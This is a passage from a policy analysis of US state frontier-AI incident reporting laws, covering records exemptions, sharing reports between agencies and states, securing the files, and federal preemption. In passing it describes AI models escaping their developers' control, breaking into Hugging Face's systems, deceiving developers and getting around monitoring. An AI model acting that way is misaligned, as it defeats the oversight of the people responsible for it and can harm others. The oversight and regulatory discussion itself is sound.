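The mistake probably came from copying. California put its duty to send summaries in the same section as its publication duties, section 22757.12, and its exemption correctly refers to that section. New York moved the duty into the section on reporting, and its exemption still points to the section on publication. (California's bill has a harmless slip of its own. The official digest printed above the text refers to catastrophic risk from "internet use".)

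A newspaper might ask DFS for every internal-use summary it received in 2027. If DFS refused under section 1422(6), the newspaper could sue, arguing that judges must read exemptions narrowly and that legislators exempted only reports made under section 1421.

DFS would probably win. The newspaper's reading would leave the phrase about internal use without effect, and courts try to avoid such readings. The act also requires a way to submit the summaries "confidentially" and restricts which staff can see them, which would make little sense if anyone could request a copy. New York's highest court ruled in 1986 that a statute can make records confidential without using any particular words if the legislators' intent is clear. DFS could also rely on the general exemption for commercial information, but it would have to show that release would substantially harm the company's competitive position,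 and a judge might protect only parts of each document.

A separate clause, which does not mention section 1421, exempts any report that DIGIT sends to another government body. Read literally, the wording would have the odd effect of protecting a summary from records requests better in the attorney general's files than in DIGIT's own.

The error is therefore unlikely to expose a summary, but a lawsuit could take a year or more. Until a court rules, a cautious company has one more reason to send the one-sentence summary that the law seems to allow. Legislators could correct the error by changing one digit.

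### Passing reports to other agencies

New York gives DIGIT wide discretion over sharing. The act's suggested factors include how severe an incident was, whether the risk continues, what other laws require and whether agencies need to coordinate. If a model has broken into a hospital's computers, for example, DIGIT could send the report to the state health department the same day.

The office also "shall consider" sending reports and summaries to the attorney general, "as appropriate". Officials must consider it, but they can decide against it every time. The act doesn't require them to record their reasons, so outsiders could not easily tell whether they had considered it at all.

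If DIGIT forwards everything, developers will write to it as they would to a prosecutor, but if it forwards almost nothing, the ASSET Unit will have few cases.

DIGIT could publish a policy saying that it will forward a report when a person has been seriously hurt, when the company missed the 72-hour deadline without a good explanation, or when staff suspect a false statement, and that it will otherwise try to resolve questions with the company first. Developers that report promptly and honestly would then know roughly what to expect.

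California's rule leaves more doubt about internal-use summaries. SB 53 lists incident reports and employees' reports as material that Cal OES and the attorney general may share, but it doesn't list the summaries. Combined with the need-to-know rule, the omission suggests that Cal OES should keep them to itself. On that reading, Cal OES couldn't show the attorney general a summary that appeared to be false, although only the attorney general can seek a penalty for it. Cal OES could reasonably reply that the attorney general's lawyers have a specific need to know, but legislators could easily have settled the point by adding summaries to the list.

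### The annual reports

The laws make each office report once a year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, using "anonymized and aggregated" information. Neither office may include anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

California's first report isn't due yet. SB 53 requires it "beginning January 1, 2027", but it is unclear whether Cal OES must finish it by that day or sometime that year. An August 2026 copy of Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* lists no report on SB 53.

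State law, as reproduced by FindLaw, sets two other deadlines for the cybersecurity center that hosts the SB 53 portal. A report to the legislature covering the 2024–25 fiscal year is due by 31 December 2026, and the center must develop a California AI cybersecurity playbook by 1 January 2027.

SB 53 requires Cal OES to send its report to the governor and, through the state's standard procedure for agency reports, to the legislature, but doesn't require it to post the report on its own website. The California State Assembly's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports Received* (2026) shows how the chief clerk logs each report's title, date and sender and the committee that receives it. A public website lists the reports, so a reader could find out that the legislature had received the Cal OES report even if Cal OES never announced it.

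New York's report goes to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each legislative chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each of two technology committees. The act doesn't require DIGIT to publish the report, but anyone could request a copy because the exemption for incident reports doesn't cover it. The report must contain more than California's, including incident information, anything DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, any changes it recommends to the act, and other relevant developments.

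Both offices count incidents they have reviewed, which may be fewer than they received. If a developer reports an incident on 28 December and staff finish reviewing it in January, it could take a year to appear in a total.

California's first report will probably omit the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of 2026, because Cal OES decided that it fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The agency could still mention the attack, since OpenAI has described it publicly, and leaving it out would give legislators a distorted picture of the year's AI incidents.

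### How a small number can identify a company

Crowell & Moring counted a handful of models above the computing threshold, and they belong to even fewer companies. Anonymous totals work well when they cover thousands of people or businesses, but badly when they cover so few.

Suppose New York has six frontier developers, two of which use models to run laboratory equipment, and one incident occurred in 2027. The table shows what a reader could work out from different descriptions of the incident.

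| What DIGIT writes | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|
| "One incident" | Each company has about a one-in-six chance of being responsible |
| "One incident, during internal use, that injured a person" | Probably one of the two companies with automated laboratories |
| The same, with the month | Possibly the company itself, if a local newspaper reported an accident that month |
| "Fewer than ten incidents" | Nothing about any company, and not even whether an incident happened |

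Rivals can work out more than the public can. If DIGIT reports two incidents and a company knows that one was its own, it knows that only five companies could have had the other. Comparing two states' totals can also reveal information. If California counts three incidents for 2027 and New York counts two, one company apparently had an incident that it didn't report in New York, perhaps because it kept that model out of the state.

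The usual remedy is to withhold small counts. Medicare doesn't let researchers publish any count of patients between one and ten. A frontier AI office that followed the same rule might publish nothing for years. Combining several years of data would help, but a legislator deciding in 2027 whether to change the law can't wait until 2030.

Being identified may not hurt a company much after the worst incidents. If a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, the public will know whose it was long before the annual report comes out. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed their models' escapes last summer. Anonymity matters more for less extreme incidents, such as a model caught deceiving its developer. Officials most need companies to report those incidents, and companies have the most to lose if the reports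 are traced to them.

A total of zero would be hard to interpret too. Suppose five reportable incidents happen in a year and each independently has a 20% chance of being reported. There is then about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that the office receives no reports and publishes a total of zero, which would suggest to the public that no serious incidents had happened.

Ziosi's study suggests that California's experience could inform federal law, but federal lawmakers could learn little from a single-digit total. Widening the definition would help because a larger number of less severe events would be easier to anonymize and would show trends, though one developer could still account for most of them.

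The offices can also publish numbers that don't concern incidents. DIGIT will know from its register how many companies owe summaries, so it could report, for example, that seven developers owed 28 summaries in a year and that 25 arrived on time. That would show the public whether companies were complying without revealing any company's risks. Cal OES, which has no register, could publish only the number it received.

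Officials can also be open about their own methods. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticizes a secretive federal process for reviewing new models but accepts that some secrecy is reasonable. She cites export controls, where for decades the government published the technical limits that decided which encryption and computing products needed review but kept its assessment methods classified. DIGIT could similarly publish what it expects in a summary and how it sorts incident reports, and keep the contents of each file secret.

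Under California's November recommendations, Cal OES would have to investigate any emergency shutdown of a model, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Public guidance that told every developer to check for a particular weakness would be more useful than a count, and it wouldn't need to name the company whose model was shut down.

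### Sharing reports among the states

The 47 states without a comparable frontier AI law receive none of these filings, although their residents use the same models. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York share its confidential reports with those states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. He is particularly concerned about internal models, and under his proposal an official in Ohio could learn about a dangerous model before its release without Ohio passing a law or building a portal.

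New York's act seems to allow this, because the phrase "other governmental entities" is not limited to New York's own agencies. DFS is also unusually well suited to it, because it already shares supervisory information with other states' financial regulators, while an emergency agency would have had to set up new arrangements.

One candidate for the platform is the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, which state regulators use to license mortgage lenders and other financial companies. A federal statute protects confidential information in that system and overrides state public-records laws that would otherwise expose it. But the statute lets officials share the information only with regulators who oversee mortgages or financial services. Most states would want their emergency agency, technology department or attorney general to read a report about a rogue AI model, and those officials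 might not qualify. A court might also doubt that Congress meant to protect AI safety reports in a law about mortgage licensing.

If that protection doesn't apply, each state's own records law does. New York can exempt a report from its Freedom of Information Law, even after DIGIT sends it to another agency, but it can't exempt the report from Ohio's. DIGIT could require recipients to sign a confidentiality agreement, but an agency generally can't avoid its own state's records law by contract. Letting officials read reports on the platform without downloading them would reduce the risk of disclosure, though some states' laws might still treat what their officials read as a public record.

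Sharing would also run mostly from New York to California. California's list of permitted recipients doesn't clearly include other states, since "appropriate state agencies" probably means California's own, and the internal-use summaries aren't on the list of things to share. This matters less because a developer can send the same summary to both offices, and New York is free to pass on its copy.

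The developers' likely reaction is a more serious limit. A company may be fairly candid in a summary it expects one office to read, but its lawyers will cut everything the law doesn't require if it expects 50 states to read it, including attorneys general already investigating the company. DIGIT could start by sharing incident reports and brief warnings, and share a full summary only when another state has a specific need for it.

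Neither California's nor New York's law sets up a regular exchange between the offices. In 2026 the states have cooperated most visibly through their attorneys general, for example in the 42-state investigation of OpenAI that the New York attorney general's office helped run. That investigation covers one company, so it doesn't give an emergency official in another state access to DIGIT's files.

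States have a channel for urgent technical warnings in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which state and local governments exchange information about cyberattacks. Cal OES' cybersecurity center has described its part in it. The channel would suit a message such as "AI agents are entering servers through this flaw; install the patch", which doesn't need to name a company. It isn't designed for a developer's confidential account of how its unreleased model behaves.

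### Keeping the files safe

A break-in at DIGIT or Cal OES might expose descriptions of unreleased models, the ways those models had got around monitoring, and the safeguards that had failed. It wouldn't expose model weights, because neither law requires companies to send them. In California, a breach of the attorney general's files could also identify employees who had reported their own companies.

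In January 2024, hackers got into an online tool in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but it warned companies that they might have seen the files. Officials can also expose information by accident, as California's Department of Justice did in June 2022 with personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed guns.

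Cal OES's cybersecurity center is used to handling sensitive material, and the state updated its security plan for government agencies this year to deal with AI-enabled attacks, according to an August release from the Governor of California (2026). But the center is also an obvious target, partly because it holds so much other material. Members of the public use the same portal link as developers, so staff should open files from strangers on computers that can't reach the developers' summaries.

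The risk of a leak grows with each office that holds a copy of the reports. If each office had a 1% chance of a serious leak in a year (an invented figure), independent of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3% with three offices and about 40% with 50. A single platform that only displays the reports would avoid making 50 copies, but a break-in there would expose every report.

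These files will probably become more sensitive. The recommendations announced by the Governor of California would require independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. UA.News reports that the outside verifiers would give state regulators unredacted findings. Those findings could describe tests that defeated a model's safeguards, in enough detail for someone else to repeat them.

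Officials can limit the damage by collecting less. An office usually needs to know that a safeguard failed, how often and what the company did about it. It seldom needs the exact prompts that defeated the safeguard. When it does, officials could ask to read them at the company's premises without taking a copy. Illinois's auditors may have to work this way, but DIGIT would need the company's consent to do so. Neither frontier AI law tells the offices when to delete old files, so each office should set a schedule. A detailed account of a weakness that the developer fixed three years ago is of little use to an official, but it could still help someone attack a similar model.

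## Fitting state reporting to federal law

From January 2027, a developer whose model escapes its control and injures someone may have to report the accident to California, New York and Illinois. If Congress creates its own reporting system, the developer could have to file a fourth report. Legislators in California and New York planned for this by allowing a federal reporting standard to replace the state's. The White House and some members of Congress would rather end the state reports.

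### Letting a federal report count

The California and New York clauses are nearly identical in the texts published by CounselStack and the New York State Senate. Cal OES and DIGIT may each adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require reports to the state.

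A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the state office. It then complies with the state's incident-reporting rule as long as it meets the federal standard. If it fails to do so, it also violates the state law.

If both states designate a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, a developer that has made the declaration and reports an injury on the fifth day breaks California's law. Without the declaration, it would have had ten more days to report.

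In return, the developer avoids filling in a second form. In New York it must still send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when it files the original, so DIGIT loses almost no information. California doesn't require copies, so Cal OES might learn about an accident from the news. Its annual totals would also fall as developers switched to the federal system, which could look like an improvement in safety. Designation is optional, though, so Cal OES could wait until the federal agency agreed to forward copies.

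A designation affects only incident reports. Large developers would still have to publish frameworks, send both states their internal-use summaries, and, in New York, register and pay a fee.

Each office must revoke a designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies, but changing a regulation usually takes months. If a federal agency extended its deadline from 72 hours to 30 days, developers that had made the declaration could follow the weaker rule until the state finished revoking the designation.

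### What the offices could designate

No federal measure clearly met the conditions by early December 2026, so neither office had anything suitable to designate.

The most prominent candidate is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the one-page document commits the companies to internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. The article mentions no duty to report incidents. President Trump called the standards "morally binding", but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the accord seems to have no legal force.

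In June, Trump also ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Examining models before release is different from collecting reports when something goes wrong. The firm adds that a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, will report on AI's risks and opportunities by 1 February 2027, 120 days after its announcement on 4 October. The task force could recommend a reporting standard.

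A 2022 federal law directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to require reports of major cyber incidents from companies that run critical infrastructure. The law could cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, depending on who the victim is, but not an incident in which a model deceives its developer or injures a laboratory technician.

Two bills might eventually produce a candidate for state designation. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary program, run by the federal standards agency NIST, for collecting reports of AI flaws and failures. A state could designate guidance from such a program if it were strict enough, and the guidance would bind any developer that declared it would follow it. The other bill has one Republican sponsor and went to committee in June, according to LegiScan's *AI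 Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

The reporting rule in a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, is the closest match. But as introduced, the bill would also stop states from enforcing the laws under which Cal OES and DIGIT could designate the rule.

### What the December 2025 order can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

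An executive order directs federal officials and can't repeal a state law. Federal law overrides state law only when it comes from the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress authorized an agency to write. SB 53 therefore took effect on schedule three weeks after Trump signed the order. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this legal argument against each of the administration's attempts to override state AI laws.

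**Lawsuits.** The Justice Department can ask a judge to strike down SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it would have to rely mainly on the Constitution because Congress has passed no law on frontier AI for them to contradict. It doesn't appear to have sued over either law as of early December 2026. In November the department announced a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which takes over the earlier group's work, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Challenging state laws is now at most one of the task force's jobs, alongside matters such as fraud and misuse by foreign governments.

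A lawsuit can lead a state to change its law before any court rules, as happened in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination, and Colorado replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026.

The order's funding condition applies to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays states to extend internet service. The government originally allotted about $1.86 billion to California and $665 million to New York, but the condition affects only what remains after the states pay to build networks. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on its grants clearly, and Congress didn't mention AI laws when it created this program in 2021, so a state that lost money would have a good argument in court. Neither DIGIT nor Cal OES's work under SB 53 depends on the program, so any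 pressure would fall on the governor and legislators.

**Federal agencies.** In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. The statement would give the commission's view of the law, which judges could reject. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. That standard would be a more direct threat to DIGIT and Cal OES, but the FCC regulates communications, and Congress hasn't clearly given it authority over AI developers.

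The White House has had more success pressing legislators who haven't yet passed a law. Utah's HB 286 used the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law and would have required incident reports within 15 days. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in 2027. Elsewhere, Hochul signed the rewritten RAISE Act six weeks after the letter, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July.

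### What Congress has proposed

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Most later proposals to override state laws would also set some federal rules.

| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on state collection |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Would probably stop it for three years |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's package | White House and Senate effort, reported in June | Seeks one national standard; effect depends on the final text |
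| FRONTIER Act as introduced | In House committees since 23 July | Would end it, with no time limit |
| FRONTIER Act as Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it | Summary published 19 November, no full text | Would keep state rules that are stricter than the federal ones |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | House bill for a voluntary program | Would probably leave it alone |

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the Great American AI Act. The act would override for three years state regulation aimed at AI model development and leave general laws in place, according to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors free enterprise. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the override could cover all three frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of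 state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the override.

Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) reported in June that the draft was unlikely to be Congress's main AI bill. The White House and Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, were then working on a package that included protections for children and creators. Her spokesperson said the package would not block every state law on AI or child safety.

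### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Obernolte and Trahan replaced their draft with the FRONTIER Act in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive registrations, incident reports and quarterly internal-use summaries from developers. The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with the two state laws.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
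|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control or theft of weights | Reportable only if someone is hurt | Reportable only if someone is hurt | Always reportable |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Schedule for summaries | Developer can change it | DIGIT must agree to a change | Under Secretary must agree to a change |
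| Maximum penalty for one missed report | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | $1 million for each day |

Under the federal definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control, even though nobody was hurt. The bill would also require "a summary of an assessment" every quarter, while the states ask for a summary of "any assessment". The federal wording makes it harder for a company to skip the summary on the grounds that it did no assessment.

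The federal government could therefore learn more than the states do now. But section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. New York could argue that its duties aren't "new" because they existed before the federal law, but a judge who consulted the summary would probably reject that argument.

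The bill would let state attorneys general choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers for the federal penalties, although the US attorney general could put a state's case on hold by suing over the same violation. It wouldn't give emergency agencies or financial regulators the same access, so DIGIT's technical staff might never see a report that the lawyers in the ASSET Unit received.

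Section 9 would stop states from enforcing their rules as soon as the bill became law, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting system. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, developers might have nowhere to send a federal report until 28 August. Congress could close this gap by keeping the state rules in force until the federal system opened.

SB 53's protections for employees would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because they cover how a company treats its staff, not what it must disclose. Their survival matters because the federal bill has no channel for whistleblowers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out. Section 9 of the bill also preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, so California's attorney general could probably continue his public nuisance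 suit against OpenAI.

There is a good argument for a single federal office. Commerce would oversee developers wherever they trained their models, and it could hire one team of experts, whereas each state needs its own. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that neither Cal OES nor DIGIT has. But if the Secretary or the Under Secretary neglected the job, no state office would be collecting the same information. Trump, who described the September accord as "self-policing", appoints the Secretary, who would appoint the Under Secretary.

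### After the November elections

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act for the new Congress and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

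Her summary of 19 November changes the override to floor preemption, meaning the federal act would override state laws that protect people less than it does but would let states go further.

Judges would find it hard to decide which law protects people more. California's and New York's incident rules are both weaker than the July bill's because they leave out escapes and thefts that hurt nobody. But both state laws count some companies as large developers that the federal bill does not, such as one with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $700 million on AI over three years. If judges compared the laws clause by clause, the states could keep their registration and summary duties for that company but lose their incident rules. Comparing whole statutes might give a different answer. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by listing the state laws that survive.

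The July bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so Trahan will have to introduce a new one. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, El Cronista reports. If he vetoed the new bill and every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The state laws will most likely stay in force in 2027 with no federal system beside them.

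### The interstate commerce objection

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has not acted.

A developer usually trains one model for the whole country. If New York regulates a model built in San Francisco, New York's voters impose costs on people who can't vote there. Fifty states could each require a different form, deadline and audit, and a company can't easily make a separate frontier model for each.

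The best reply comes from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a state law is invalid simply because most of its effects fall elsewhere. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, and farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. SB 53 and the RAISE Act burden out-of-state companies less than the pork law did, since a developer can comply without changing its model. They also treat local and out-of-state companies alike.

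Most of the justices in *Ross* also kept an older test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a judge can strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. A law requiring only short incident reports would easily pass. The annual audit that Illinois requires costs much more, but the expense is still tiny for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

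State laws can differ without making compliance impossible. A developer that reports within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's. Every state has had its own law on notifying people of data breaches since 2018, and national companies comply with all of them. The objection would be much stronger if one state required something that another prohibited.

### The compelled speech objection

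The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services.

Opponents can argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is neither factual nor uncontroversial. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and part of the risk comes from information that models give users, which is arguably speech.

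Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California help developers who challenge state reporting requirements. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. Businesses had to give those assessments to the state on request but did not have to publish them, so the requirement to submit internal-use summaries may be open to challenge even though the summaries are confidential.

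California's strongest answer is that those laws forced companies to give opinions about lawful expression, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. Governments have long required companies to report drug side effects and workplace injuries, which also involves some judgment. SB 53 leaves the conclusion to the developer, which can write that its risks are negligible if it believes so in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

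Incident reports are the duty safest from legal challenge, because they require only a date, a short description and the reasons an event qualifies. The summaries and frameworks are more vulnerable, especially the parts about what information a model might give someone who wants to build a weapon. A judge could block those parts and leave the incident reporting requirement in force.

### What developers want

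The industry's main argument for overriding state AI laws is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that doing so would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

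Those figures are weak evidence about frontier reporting, because most of the 131 laws cover other subjects and very few companies are large frontier developers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. That is a fair point about laws on chatbots or age checks, but a small business that only uses a frontier model doesn't have to report to these offices.

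Schruers also said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that companies want a consistent national approach. Butler, the privacy advocate, agreed that Congress should lead but wanted it to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia, a Republican who wrote a state frontier bill, opposes broad preemption. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep state authority over matters such as fraud and children's safety. On that division, he is closer to the industry than his opposition to broad preemption suggests.

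The leading developers have been more supportive of state reporting than their trade groups have. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, though it said it would prefer a federal law, and later supported Illinois's bill. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of its own rules. When Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI praised the law for creating a path toward harmonization with the federal government. Since the Hugging Face attack, the company has asked California to strengthen the law.

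These positions partly serve the companies' own interests. A large developer already writes most of the required documents, so a uniform rule adds little to its workload and makes its competitors do the same work. A federal law that replaced the state ones would also spare it from negotiating with new officials every time another state passed a bill.

The states could remove some of the duplication without waiting for Congress or for a federal standard they could designate. California and New York require the same four items in an incident report, so Cal OES and DIGIT could agree on one form and let a developer send it to both offices at once. Each state would keep its own deadline.
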